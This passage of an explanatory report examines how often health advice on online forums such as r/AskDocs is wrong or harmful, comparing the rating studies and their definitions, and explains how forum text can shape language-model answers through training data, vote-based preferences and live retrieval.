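# Harmful Advice in Online Health Forums and What It Implies for Language Models Trained on Them

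## What are health forums, and how does a language model come to learn from them?

A health forum is a public online space where people ask for and give health advice. The term covers discussion boards, mailing lists, question-and-answer sites and subreddits, which are topic groups on Reddit. The people who answer may be doctors, patients with the same illness or anyone else with an opinion. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that developers collect from across the internet, including forum threads. Advice written for one person can therefore influence what a chatbot tells many others.

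In *Assessing Large Language Models in Building a Structured Dataset*, Snell, Westhoff and colleagues (2025) counted 1,016,229 posts and 2,122,081 comments on r/AskDocs, a subreddit for medical questions, between July 2013 and October 2022. Many people reach Reddit without setting out to go there, because search engines supply 42.8% of its traffic, according to Chan, Fung and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit*.

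### An invented thread

Suppose a man of 46 opens a thread titled "Best cream for piles?" He has had bright red blood in his stool for three weeks and wants something from the pharmacy. Within the hour, a member with no medical training replies: "Most bleeding like that is just piles. You get them from sitting on cold stone. Any cream works, no need to bother a doctor." The reply gets 41 upvotes and 3 downvotes. The next morning, a member tagged "Physician" writes that three weeks of bleeding needs an examination, even if piles turn out to be the cause. The correction gets 6 upvotes. By then the man has thanked the first member and bought the cream.

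Blood in the stool is an alarm symptom, meaning it calls for prompt medical examination, but the man has already diagnosed himself and asks only about the cream. Clinicians on r/AskDocs regularly see such questions. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 in which the clinician corrected an assumption instead of answering the question as asked.

A reply's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, so 38 for the cream and 6 for the examination. Votes determine how visible a post is on Reddit, so someone who finds the thread a year later will probably read about the cream first. *Exploring the Use of Social Media for Medical Problem Solving* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of the subreddit r/medical_advice, treats a vote as a sign of agreement, relevance or perceived quality, but the total doesn't show which of these a voter had in mind. Scores are also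 often very low, and the average post on r/medical_advice had a score of 2.

To earn a clinician's tag on r/AskDocs, a member sends the moderators, who run the subreddit, a photograph of an employment badge next to a handwritten username. Outsiders mostly have to trust that check. For instance, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* used replies with the "Physician" tag without independently verifying the credentials.

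Moderators can also delete the reply about the cream. According to Sambara and colleagues, moderators on r/AskDocs exclude pseudoscientific advice, paid answers and AI-generated text. A moderator who reads the remark about cold stone would have to judge whether it counts as pseudoscience, but it's possible that no moderator will read it.

### Who answers and who checks

Other sites would handle the same question differently. On an open peer board, anyone may answer and nobody has to check the answers. A board without votes would show the replies in the order they were posted, with the wrong one at the top because it came first. *Emerging Patient-Driven Health Care Models* reports that around 2009, about half of the patient-focused health networks also had some form of question-and-answer service with physicians.

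A mailing list sends each message by email to every subscriber. Meier, Lyons and colleagues (2007), in *How Cancer Survivors Provide Support on Cancer-Related Internet Mailing Lists*, studied ten lists with a total of 9,881 subscribers, all hosted by the Association of Cancer Online Resources, an American non-profit. Most of the volunteers who ran these lists were cancer survivors or the bereaved spouses and friends of former members. They corrected misconceptions but tried to step in as seldom as possible. The correction about the bleeding might well come from the list's owner, and it would reach every subscriber, just as the error did. The association also kept public archives, so people could still read the messages after the conversation ended.

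Voted question-and-answer sites rely on readers to check the answers. Yahoo Answers, which has since closed, was the best-known general site of this kind, and people also used it to ask about health. Members voted, and the asker could mark one reply as the best answer. The man with the bleeding would probably have chosen the reply recommending the cream before the physician arrived. Ameri, Keeling and Salehnejad (2020) compared nine question-and-answer platforms in *You Get What You Pay for* and found that they differed in nearly every aspect of their design: whether answerers needed credentials, earned money or put their outside reputation at stake, and whether readers could vote.

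Subreddits that verify clinicians mix these arrangements. Laypeople and professionals answer side by side, readers vote on both, and only the tag distinguishes them. Tagged comments can be rare. On r/medical_advice, medical professionals wrote 55,296 of the 528,383 comments that Zhao and colleagues analysed, or 10.5% (the paper gives 12%). Nurses wrote over half of those, and the count includes students. Physicians wrote about 2% of all comments.

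On paid platforms only doctors answer. *Factors Influencing Doctors' Participation in the Provision of Medical Services* (Si, Wu and Liu, 2020) describes how this works on the Chinese site 120ask.com. A patient posts a question with a deadline and a reward of up to 100 yuan, about $14. Doctors compete to answer, and the patient gives the reward to the doctor whose reply they think is best. They may prefer the doctor with the more comforting reply. The site's consultation records are public, so anyone can copy these exchanges too.

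### How a model learns from text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. They collect and clean text, pretrain the model on it, train it further for its intended use, and then connect it to other software, for example to give it web access.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. For example, the next word in the thread after "no need to bother a" is "doctor". If the model gave "doctor" a probability of *p*, the training procedure computes a penalty of −log *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty slightly smaller next time. The penalty doesn't depend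 on whether the text is true, so training on either the line about the cream or the physician's correction makes the model slightly more likely to produce that text in a similar setting.

The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model Olmo 3 7B on 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). A single thread hardly matters at that scale, but the same mistake repeated in thousands of threads can. Developers may also continue training on text they have chosen more carefully. For Olmo 3 they added a stage of 100 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 22.5% of these came from pages in a high-quality part of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so web pages can influence the model in both stages.

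A pretrained model continues the text it is given, so if its input looks like the man's question, it may produce a plausible thread, including the bad reply. Developers make the model behave like an assistant through post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions with good answers. They also have people compare answers, then train the model to be more likely to give the kind those people preferred. For mathematics and code, software can check the result and supply the reward automatically. Medical advice is seldom as easy to check, so training relies more on the raters' judgement.

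Retrieval, unlike training, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system looks up web pages while it is answering and adds their text to the model's input, along with the user's question. If a page disappears, it stops influencing new answers, whereas a model trained on the page keeps what it learned until someone trains it again.

### Four routes from the thread to an answer

The thread about the bleeding could reach a chatbot's answer through a web crawl, a purpose-built dataset of medical dialogues, votes used as ratings, or live retrieval. Each route carries over different parts of the thread.

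A web crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. If it reaches the thread on the first evening, it saves the advice about the cream without the correction, and its copy remains even if a moderator deletes the bad reply a week later. Software then reduces the page to plain text, which may remove the scores and the "Physician" tag. The page may also be filtered out before training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the developers kept only the top tenth of one large web collection, as ranked by an automatic quality classifier.

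Medical dialogue sets are much smaller and more selective. Researchers take questions and answers from a forum, clean them, and use them to fine-tune or test models. One such set, MedRedQA, contains 51,000 patient questions from r/AskDocs, each paired with the top-voted reply from a verified clinician. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2025), each entry also records the reply's score and the answerer's occupation. This selection would work well on the invented thread, leaving out the layman's reply despite its 38 points and including the physician's correction. If two physicians had answered, though, the set would include only the reply with more votes.

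Other datasets draw on sites where only doctors answer questions. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) lists a dataset of 7,321 conversations from the consultation site iCliniq. The first version of cMedQA, which *BRIDGE* (2025) includes among its sources, has 54,000 questions from a Chinese health forum and more than 101,000 answers by certified doctors.

Votes can also become training material. Learning from ratings requires judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers usually have to pay people for these judgements, but forum votes are free. A developer can pair the two replies in the thread, mark the one with 38 points as better, and train the model to prefer it. Here, the physician's answer would provide the comparison that teaches the model to favour the dangerous one.

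Live retrieval gives a model the thread as it stands on the day of the question. How often it retrieves forum pages varies by product and by month. In June and July 2026, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026, *Sources of Truth*) put twenty mental health questions in English to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers above Google's search results). Social media, forums and video sites together made up 3.0% of the citations. Across all subjects, Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within a few weeks that summer, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The company that supplied those figures calls the size of the drop provisional and has not ruled out a fault in its data collection. If the drop is real, it shows how quickly retrieval from forums can decline, because changing which pages a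 model looks up does not require retraining it.

However, citations do not always show where an answer came from. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026 and estimated, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The answer included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained. The instruction may have come from training, but we cannot tell from a case like this which text it came from.

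Reddit Answers, an AI tool that Reddit built on its members' posts, has already given dangerous advice. It suggested heroin and the herbal drug kratom to people interested in pain management, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. The moderator who reported the problem had also received potentially dangerous advice on fever in newborns, mixed in with some correct steps. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reported that moderators of health subreddits complained that they could neither switch the tool off in their communities nor flag its mistakes. They could remove a member's post recommending heroin, but not a generated answer that did the same. Reddit said that it had updated the tool in response to some of their concerns.

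### Inaccurate advice, harmful advice and error rates

The layman's reply contains more than one kind of mistake. Advice is inaccurate if it conflicts with accepted medical evidence, and harmful if following it would put the asker at risk. Advice that ignores a warning sign counts as harmful. The theory about cold stone is inaccurate but harmless, while "No need to bother a doctor" is both inaccurate and harmful. "Most bleeding like that is just piles" is roughly true, but it persuades the man to stay at home.

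Ameri and colleagues had physicians rate accuracy, defined as agreement with the best evidence or with accepted practice, and they note that accurate information can still cause harm out of context. Sambara and colleagues give the example of a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin, has a red, injured toe, and asks how to remove a splinter. She needs to be in an emergency department, so even accurate instructions for removing the splinter would be the wrong response.

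Some researchers judge accuracy and harm separately, as in *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health videos on TikTok. Others partly merge them, as in the Google study, where the AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy. Where physicians had specified in advance a claim to avoid, 22.2% of the Overviews made such a claim, but the category covers claims that are "inaccurate or potentially harmful", so the figure is not a rate of harm. The Overviews earned 21.6% for completeness, which includes mentioning the symptoms to watch for. An answer that omits those symptoms can be dangerous even if it contains no false sentences.

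A forum's error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate of a model trained on it, because the model also learns from other text. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of forum replies about bleeding tell the asker to wait, that 2% of other pages do, and that forum replies make up a tenth of all the text on the subject. Then the bad advice appears in 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8% of that text. It is realistic to assume that a model trains on other sources too. The OLMo 2 corpus, for example, combined web pages with academic papers and Wikipedia, among other sources.

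A model that reproduced this mixture faithfully would give the bad advice about 5% of the time. But a model's predictions depend on its input, and a question worded like a forum post makes a forum-style reply more likely, which could push the figure back towards 30%. If the system always picks the most likely answer, an error found in a minority of pages may never appear, while an error that most pages share may appear every time.

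Post-training changes the rate again. Post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining total, but it is the stage that teaches a model how to answer a person who asks for help. Examples written by careful doctors could teach the model to send the man for an examination even if most of the threads in its corpus recommend the cream. Ratings from people who like reassurance could instead teach it to recommend the cream, even if most of the threads recommend an examination.

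## How often is health advice on forums wrong, and how often is it dangerous?

Researchers who have rated forum advice report error rates from zero to about half. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted and what they called an error. Raters who judged individual pieces of advice usually found roughly 5% to 25% of them inaccurate. Harmful advice was less common than inaccurate advice on average, but its rate was much higher in threads where the asker had mentioned an alarm symptom.

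### One forum, six rates

*Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* (Kamiński, Borger and colleagues, 2020) examined the stomach and bowel section of a popular Polish health forum. People could post anonymously without registering, and moderators rarely intervened. The researchers downloaded every available thread in August 2018 and removed advertisements and off-topic posts. This left 2,717 threads, begun between 2010 and 2018, and they analysed 3,550 replies.

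Two of the study's authors independently sorted the replies. They rated a reply rational if it was medically justifiable, neutral if it probably wouldn't help but carried little risk, and harmful if it ignored an alarm symptom or suggested something risky. Replies that played down a worrying test result or sent someone to an alternative practitioner instead of a doctor also counted as harmful. A gastroenterologist ruled on the 316 replies (8.9%) that needed a further opinion. Under these rules, telling the man with three weeks of bleeding that there was "no need to bother a doctor" would count as harmful.

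The team judged 1,257 replies rational, 693 neutral and 157 harmful. Another 1,440 did not address the asker's problem. The 157 harmful replies were in 87 threads, and the rates based on these two counts are quite different depending on the denominator. Some of the rates below come from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its counts.

| What one counts | Harmful | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
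| All replies | 157 | 3,550 | 4.4% |
| Replies that addressed the problem | 157 | 2,107 | 7.5% |
| All threads | 87 | 2,717 | 3.2% |
| Threads with at least one relevant answer | 87 | 1,172 | 7.4% |
| Answered threads with an alarm symptom | 42 | 159 | 26.4% |
| Answered threads without an alarm symptom | 45 | 1,013 | 4.4% |

The 4.4% in the abstract covers all replies, but two fifths of those contained no advice on the problem, so 7.5% is the better estimate of how often advice is dangerous. Someone who copied the whole forum to train a language model would collect the irrelevant replies too, so 4.4% is the better estimate for training data. Neither number is a very good measure of the risk to an asker, who reads a thread rather than one random reply.

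Harmful replies came in clusters, with 7.4% of threads containing at least one and nearly two in each of those threads. Answered threads had an average of 1.8 replies that addressed the problem, and 7.5% of such replies were harmful. If every thread had about 1.8 of these replies and the harmful ones were spread at random, about 13% of threads would contain at least one (1 − (1 − 0.075)^1.8). Some of the clustering may only reflect that long threads have more replies of every kind.

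Harmful advice was far more common in threads that mentioned an alarm symptom. Kamiński and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the effect of each symptom while holding the others fixed. When the asker mentioned blood in the stool, the odds of the thread containing harmful advice were 6.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.2). The odds were 3.7 times as high for weight loss and 3.4 times as high for pain in the lower right of the abdomen, where appendicitis usually hurts. For inflammatory bowel disease they were 4.6 times as high, but that estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 1.04 to 20.6.

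Part of this gap follows from how harmful advice is defined. Recommending herbal tea to someone with bloating is neutral, but the same reply becomes harmful if the person has also lost ten kilos without trying, because it ignores an alarm symptom. So members may have given much the same advice to everyone, with the danger depending on the asker's symptoms. The finding still matters, because tea is a worse answer for the person losing weight, but it doesn't show that people on the forum reason worse about serious symptoms than about trivial ones.

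The count of good advice also needs care, because the study classed every suggestion to see a doctor as rational. A member with no medical knowledge could have every reply classed as rational by repeating that suggestion. It appeared in 615 of the 1,257 rational replies, so only 642 replies, or 18% of all replies, were classed as rational for another reason.

### Raters often disagree

Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) reached a more positive conclusion in *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, but they measured something different. They picked 25 threads about diabetes, HIV and chickenpox from Reddit, the British parenting site Mumsnet and the health site Patient. In each, the asker could have gone to a clinician and probably should have. Seventeen people, eight of them doctors, rated whole threads on five criteria: how accurate the information was, how complete, how sensible, how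 useful, and whether a reader would act appropriately on it. Each criterion was scored from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), for a total between 5 and 25.

Of the raters' 78 full assessments, 25 gave scores of 5 to 10 (the best band), 38 gave 11 to 15, 12 gave 16 to 20 and 3 gave 21 to 25 (the worst). Cole and colleagues concluded that the threads were about four times as likely as not to contain information of high or reasonably high quality.

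But 3 out of 78 is a share of assessments, not of threads or replies. The three bad assessments concerned three different threads, so 12% of the threads received the worst band from at least one rater. All three assessments came from doctors, and in each case another doctor rated the same thread considerably better. Laypeople were more cautious with their marks, and only one of the ten lowest assessments came from a layperson. A panel with fewer doctors would probably have made the forums look safer.

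Raters disagreed most over a Mumsnet thread in which a mother asked whether five months was too young to expose her baby to chickenpox on purpose. Three doctors gave it totals of 10, 15 and 23, which span most of the available scale. Some parents in the thread saw little harm in the idea because their own babies had come through the illness without trouble, while others called it dangerous and several told her not to do it. A doctor could reasonably give the thread a 10 when scoring the discussion as a whole, but might give it a 23 if worried that the mother would read only the bad advice. The scoring form had no instructions on this choice that were clear enough to produce agreement.

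A thread could be rated poorly for leaving out important advice, even if nobody had posted anything false. One of the three worst ratings went to a Reddit thread in which a person with HIV asked how others dealt with depression. The doctor marked it down because nobody had encouraged the person to get professional help. Across the study, raters cited incompleteness in 18 assessments and inaccuracy in 11.

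Reference books seem like a more objective standard than a panel. *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) checked six months of advice on the parenting sites BabyCenter and WhattoExpect against four reference books that compile medical evidence for clinicians. The books at least partly supported 54.1% of the advice on BabyCenter and 47.2% on WhattoExpect, and at least partly refuted 16.2% and 6.3%, respectively.

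Much of the advice fell into neither group. For about a quarter of the advice on each site, Farrell found no evidence either way, often because it concerned natural remedies that nobody has studied properly. The rest dealt with prevention, such as vaccination and sleep, which the study left out. Of the advice Farrell could check, the books refuted about 23% on BabyCenter and 12% on WhattoExpect. These rates could overstate or understate the problem, depending on whether the unstudied remedies are mostly harmless or bad for babies.

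Farrell, a librarian, did all the coding alone and acknowledges that a clinician might have helped. Farrell concludes that the forums are not a major concern for spreading misinformation and that people there generally don't give harmful advice. The data offer little support for the second claim, because Farrell never rated harm. Farrell also didn't check whether diagnoses were correct, although 23% of the health replies on BabyCenter and 9% on WhattoExpect offered one.

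An older study, by Hoffman-Goetz, Donelle and Thomson (2009), checked advice on type 2 diabetes from an unmoderated forum for retired people against clinical guidelines. According to Farrell, 74% of the advice agreed completely with the guidelines and 9% was inaccurate or potentially misleading. Diabetes suits this method well because doctors have written detailed guidelines for it and patients with years of experience tend to know them.

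A diagnosis made from a photograph of a rash can't be checked against a reference book. *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared 300 top Reddit comments with the opinions of three dermatologists. It found that 31% of the comments named a diagnosis that none of the dermatologists had given, but all three dermatologists agreed with each other in only 52.3% of cases.

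### Advice to change something

Most discussion on health forums consists of sympathy, personal stories and follow-up questions. Several studies suggest that the risk comes mainly from the smaller part in which members give each other advice.

*Quality of Medical Advice Provided Between Members of a Web-Based Message Board* (Knoepke, Slack and colleagues, 2018) examined a board for people with implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms. The 127 discussions studied, spanning two years, contained only 82 pieces of medical advice. The first author and a cardiologist who specialises in heart rhythm judged 50% of the advice generally appropriate, 24% inappropriate for most patients and 6% controversial. They said the remaining 20% lacked the context needed to judge it.

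General advice was more often appropriate than specific advice. For example, one member correctly told another, who was about to have an unrelated operation, to let the surgeon and anaesthetist know about the device. Another member told someone who had already had an infected implant that the risk of a second infection was below 1%, which the raters considered inappropriate. Four of the six pieces of advice about procedures were inappropriate. This is a problem for people who use such boards because, as Knoepke and colleagues point out, patients with heart disease tend to go online with very specific questions.

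Members understated the risks of operations on the device and overstated the risks of everyday activities. Some, for instance, wrongly warned others not to use electric razors. Avoiding electric razors is harmless, so the 24% includes both harmful advice and advice that is merely inaccurate, and the paper doesn't separate them.

van Berkel, Lambooij and Hegger (2015), in *Empowerment of patients in online discussions about medicine use*, did grade by risk. They collected 5,532 posts from seven Dutch message boards where people discussed medicines for diabetes, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. One of the authors, a pharmacist by training, then assessed the 2,538 posts that gave information. She or he found 67.5% harmless, 15% correct, 15% disputable and 2.5% incorrect.

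The 2.5% figure leaves out much potentially harmful advice because it covers only "incorrect" posts, defined as clearly wrong and high-risk, such as one recommending the ADHD drug Ritalin for fun. Advice that could have adverse effects if someone followed it was classed as "disputable". In these posts, members told each other to raise or lower a dose, switch drugs or stop taking them without consulting a doctor, which most clinicians would call potentially harmful. Together, the two groups make up as much as 18% of the informative posts, about seven times the share rated "incorrect" alone.

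On the ALS board, the pharmacist rated 49% of the informative posts disputable and none incorrect. Many of the disputable posts came from a single thread about an untested regimen of food supplements. Doctors can do little for people with ALS, so it makes sense that patients there would discuss experimental treatments. Van Berkel and colleagues found no posts on that board referring anyone to a doctor, whereas members of the other boards did so in almost every thread where someone wanted specific medical information.

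A newer study shows how much a forum's error rate falls when general chatter is counted. Høj, Thomsen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group*, classified 7,515 comments from 2022 in a group about asthma, allergies and eczema. They found 11% useful, 12% misleading and 77% neither. They counted a comment as misleading if it contained at least one wrong or unproven detail, which is a strict test. Of the 1,698 comments that encouraged a change in behaviour, however, 52% were misleading.

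The 52% and 12% figures almost certainly describe the same comments, counted against different totals. Fifty-two percent of 1,698 is about 883, which is just under 12% of 7,515. Three quarters of the comments had no medical content worth checking, and the rest were about as likely to mislead as to help. "About half" is safer than "52%" because the paper's own breakdown by topic adds up to 890 useful comments and 832 misleading ones.

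### Drug use, eating disorders and sexual health

Advice is probably worse for severe illnesses than for ordinary subjects like stomach complaints and children's colds, and worse where people have reasons to avoid doctors. There is some evidence for this, but it is limited.

*Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 articles and found more evidence of misinformation than of good advice, particularly for long-term and life-threatening conditions. In groups on heart failure, most of the information was of low quality, and members sometimes confirmed one another's incorrect diagnoses. In groups on sickle cell disease, most of the advice was medically inaccurate, including advice about hydroxyurea, a standard drug for the disease. Groups on endometriosis and glaucoma contained relatively little misinformation,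 although some members with glaucoma recommended marijuana.

This sounds much worse than the results above, but the review mostly covers other work. Of the rating studies described so far, it includes only the one by Cole and colleagues. Four of its 14 articles are themselves reviews, several deal with Twitter or Facebook in general, and five examined only misinformation. A search for false claims about vaccines will find them, but it doesn't measure how much good advice surrounded them. So the review is decent evidence that some communities are bad, but weak evidence about what is typical.

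The review's findings on mental health don't follow a simple pattern of risk either. A study of opioid addiction found little misinformation, although the researchers had expected the common claim that medication only replaces one drug with another. For eating disorders, the review reports a moderate amount, such as posts that treat the disorder as normal or hold up beauty as the goal. The true amount may be larger, because communities that promote eating disorders use their own codes, which researchers miss when they search for ordinary terms.

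In February 2026, *The quality and scope of health information on online drug platforms* reported on a Polish forum for people who use drugs. Four psychiatrists scored 25 randomly chosen posts on a scale from 13 to 65. The average was 35.7, a little below the midpoint of 39, which the paper describes as average quality. The score combines how well a post fits medical evidence, how much attention it pays to safety, and how authentic it is as personal experience, so a post describing a dangerous dose could still gain some points for being frank. The average therefore can't show how many posts would put a reader at risk, which is the most useful figure to have for a drug forum.

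The error rate is missing for forum advice on sexually transmitted infections. In *Requests for Diagnoses of Sexually Transmitted Diseases on a Social Media Platform*, Nobles, Leas and colleagues (2019) studied a Reddit forum with almost 17,000 posts. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they sampled 500 posts and found that 58% asked for a diagnosis. Of those requests, 31% included a photograph, and 20% came from people who wanted a second opinion on a clinician's diagnosis. Replies typically arrived within about three hours.

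This study shows that strangers were diagnosing infections from photographs in large numbers. People often cite it as evidence of dangerous advice, but Scimex notes that it did not examine how accurate the diagnoses were. *STD Patients Increasingly Seek Crowd Diagnosis* says the benefits and harms are unknown. False reassurance would matter more here than in most threads because the asker could infect someone else. A wrong answer could also lead someone who already has a correct diagnosis to reject that diagnosis.

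### Why the rates differ

Other studies vary widely in how much bad information they found. At the low end, Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam (2006) found false or misleading statements in 0.22% of the messages on a breast cancer mailing list, and *You get to know the people and whether they’re talking sense* describes a study of a diabetes forum that found no inaccurate information. *Social Media Content of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Groups and Pages on Facebook* (2021) reports potentially harmful information in 5% of 523 posts about the disease, which scars the lungs. Near the high end, researchers at Children's Hospital Boston audited ten diabetes networks and found that content on only five agreed with diabetes science, according to HCPLive's *patients should be cautious when approaching diabetes social networks* (2011).

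The table below lists the rates in ascending order. Three studies have two rows each because they use more than one counting method, and Farrell's has a row for each site.

| Study | Forum | Unit counted | Rater | Counted as wrong or harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esquivel and colleagues | Breast cancer mailing list | Messages | Researchers | False or misleading | 0.22% |
| van Berkel and colleagues | Seven Dutch boards on medicines | Posts giving information | One pharmacist | Clearly wrong and high-risk | 2.5% |
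| Cole and colleagues | Reddit, Mumsnet, Patient | Assessments of whole threads | 8 doctors, 9 laypeople | Total score in the worst band | 3.8% |
| Kamiński and colleagues | Polish stomach and bowel forum | All replies | Two authors and a gastroenterologist | Ignores an alarm symptom or is risky | 4.4% |
| *Social Media Content of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Groups and Pages on Facebook* | Facebook groups and pages | Posts | Researchers | Potentially harmful | 5% |
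| Farrell | WhattoExpect | Replies giving advice | One librarian | At least partly refuted | 6.3% |
| Hoffman-Goetz and colleagues | Diabetes forum for retired people | Pieces of advice | Researchers | Inaccurate or potentially misleading | 9% |
| Høj and colleagues | Danish Facebook group on allergic disease | All comments | Two researchers | At least one wrong or unproven detail | 12% |
| van Berkel and colleagues | Seven Dutch boards on medicines | Posts giving information | One pharmacist | Could do harm if followed ("disputable") | 15% |
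| Farrell | BabyCenter | Replies giving advice | One librarian | At least partly refuted | 16.2% |
| Knoepke and colleagues | Defibrillator board | Pieces of advice | A cardiologist and a researcher | Inappropriate for most patients | 24% |
| Kamiński and colleagues | Polish stomach and bowel forum | Answered threads with an alarm symptom | Two authors and a gastroenterologist | At least one harmful reply | 26.4% |
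| Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues | Two skin subreddits | Top comments giving a diagnosis | Three dermatologists | Diagnosis that no rater gave | 31% |
| HCPLive | Ten diabetes networks | Whole sites | Hospital researchers | Content not consistent with diabetes science | 50% |
| Høj and colleagues | Danish Facebook group on allergic disease | Comments urging a change | Two researchers | At least one wrong or unproven detail | 52% |

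A good part of the spread in these rates comes from how harm was counted, so the rates don't reliably rank forums from safe to dangerous. On the Polish forum, changing the denominator raised the rate of harm from 3.2% to 26.4% for the same replies. On the Dutch boards, counting disputable advice as harmful multiplied the rate by seven. Together, choices like these could account for most of the difference between 2.5% and 52%.

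The 0.22% is harder to explain this way. Counting every message, including condolences and news about scans, lowers the rate, and in the Danish group it did so about fourfold. But correcting the mailing list's rate by the same factor would raise it only to about 1%, so its members probably posted less incorrect information, or the raters let more of it pass.

The quality of advice also depends somewhat on the condition discussed. In the Dutch study, where one pharmacist applied the same standard throughout, high-risk errors made up 5.5% of the informative posts about ADHD, under 1% of those about diabetes and none of those about ALS. In the study by Cole and colleagues, chickenpox threads did much worse than HIV and diabetes threads, largely because of arguments over vaccination and herbal remedies. Diabetes advice did well in almost every study that judged posts or threads. It did not do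 well in the audit of whole networks, which gave each site a single rating for everything on it.

Some of these estimates are imprecise because the samples are small. The 24% for the defibrillator board comes from 20 of 82 pieces of advice, and with sampling error alone, the true rate for such a board could be anywhere from about 15% to 34%. The 50% for diabetes networks comes from ten sites.

Pooling the studies wouldn't show how often advice on a particular forum is wrong or harmful, because the studies differ too much. *Quality of Cancer-Related Information on New Media (2014-2023)* (2025) pooled studies of cancer posts across social media, a much wider field than forums, and estimated that 27% of posts contained misinformation and 21% were harmful. The confidence interval for harm ran from 9% to 37%. For misinformation, I² was 99.8%, which means that nearly all the variation between the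 studies reflected real differences in what they measured rather than chance.

It seems better to estimate the rate of harmful advice from the two studies whose definitions fit the term. They found it in 7.5% of the relevant replies on the Polish forum and between 2.5% and 18% of the informative posts on the Dutch boards. Both studies predate 2019. Nobody seems to have repeated either on a large English-language forum with several physicians rating each reply, although such forums contain the kind of text that fills most training corpora.

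### Potential harm and documented harm

All of these rates are based on raters' predictions of what could happen to someone who followed the advice in a reply. There is little evidence on whether anyone followed it and was harmed. Cole and colleagues note that researchers have documented few examples of actual harm from online health information, despite years of concern about its quality.

There is reasonable evidence that people act on what their peers tell them. *Like or Dislike?* (2016), a study of a Facebook group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer, found that the group influenced which treatments its members chose. van Berkel and colleagues cite a European survey in which 3% of patients had changed their medication because of something on the internet without consulting a professional, and 7% had made, cancelled or changed an appointment. The survey covered the whole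 internet, and making an appointment is often the right thing to do, so these figures are weak evidence of how much harm forums do.

In *Online peer support in rheumatology* (2026), clinicians described patients who had disregarded medical advice because of misinformation from online support groups. One rheumatologist mentioned exaggerated fears about how hydroxychloroquine, a drug for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, affects eyesight. Someone who stops taking it out of fear could well get worse. But these accounts are doctors' recollections, and they don't include how many patients were involved or what happened to them. Treadgold and colleagues also mention hospital admissions and deaths linked to misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic, although that evidence concerns social platforms in general.

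A few threads show what the asker did next, and these are more encouraging. In the Reddit thread that raters in the study by Cole and colleagues liked least, a parent posted a photograph of a child's spots and asked whether they were chickenpox. Two doctors found the replies very inaccurate, but some members had told the parent to see a doctor, and the parent later reported having done so. The mother on Mumsnet ended her thread by writing that the ideal age to catch chickenpox was between two and six years, so she had apparently given up the idea of exposing a five-month-old baby. Cole and colleagues take this as a sign that people can pick out the sensible advice in a mixed thread, which is probably true of some people. But two threads are very few, and askers are more likely to return to a thread if things turned out all right.

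Documented cases would be scarce even if forums did a fair amount of harm. Researchers who rate posts don't know who wrote them and can't follow up with those people. Kamiński and colleagues say they could not tell what their askers decided. A doctor who diagnoses a cancer late has no reason to suspect a forum unless the patient mentions it, and many patients won't volunteer that they took a stranger's advice. Even when the advice is known, it is hard to show that it caused the delay. If the man with the bleeding sees a doctor six months late, nobody can say for certain that he would have gone sooner without the reply about the cream, since he was already inclined to stay at home.

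The numbers for any one forum are small as well. The Polish forum had 42 threads in about eight years in which someone reported an alarm symptom and received harmful advice. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty of these people had a serious disease and that one in five of those followed the bad advice. The expected number of people harmed is 42 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.4, so a researcher who traced everyone who asked would probably find nobody who had been harmed. At the same rates, many people would be harmed across thousands of forums, but each of their doctors would see at most one such patient in a career.

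The lack of documented cases therefore shouldn't be very reassuring. It loosely limits how large the problem could be, because hospitals would have noticed if a large share of harmful replies quickly caused obvious injuries such as poisonings. But it can't rule out many slow harms, such as late diagnoses and abandoned treatments, which are the harms one would expect from the advice that raters flagged.

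The rates also leave out people who asked for advice and got none. On the Polish forum, 309 threads mentioned an alarm symptom, and 150 of them never received an answer that addressed the problem. Some of the people who posted them presumably went to a doctor. Others may have taken the lack of a relevant answer to mean that the symptom wasn't worth worrying about.

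## Do votes and "best answer" marks pick out sound advice?

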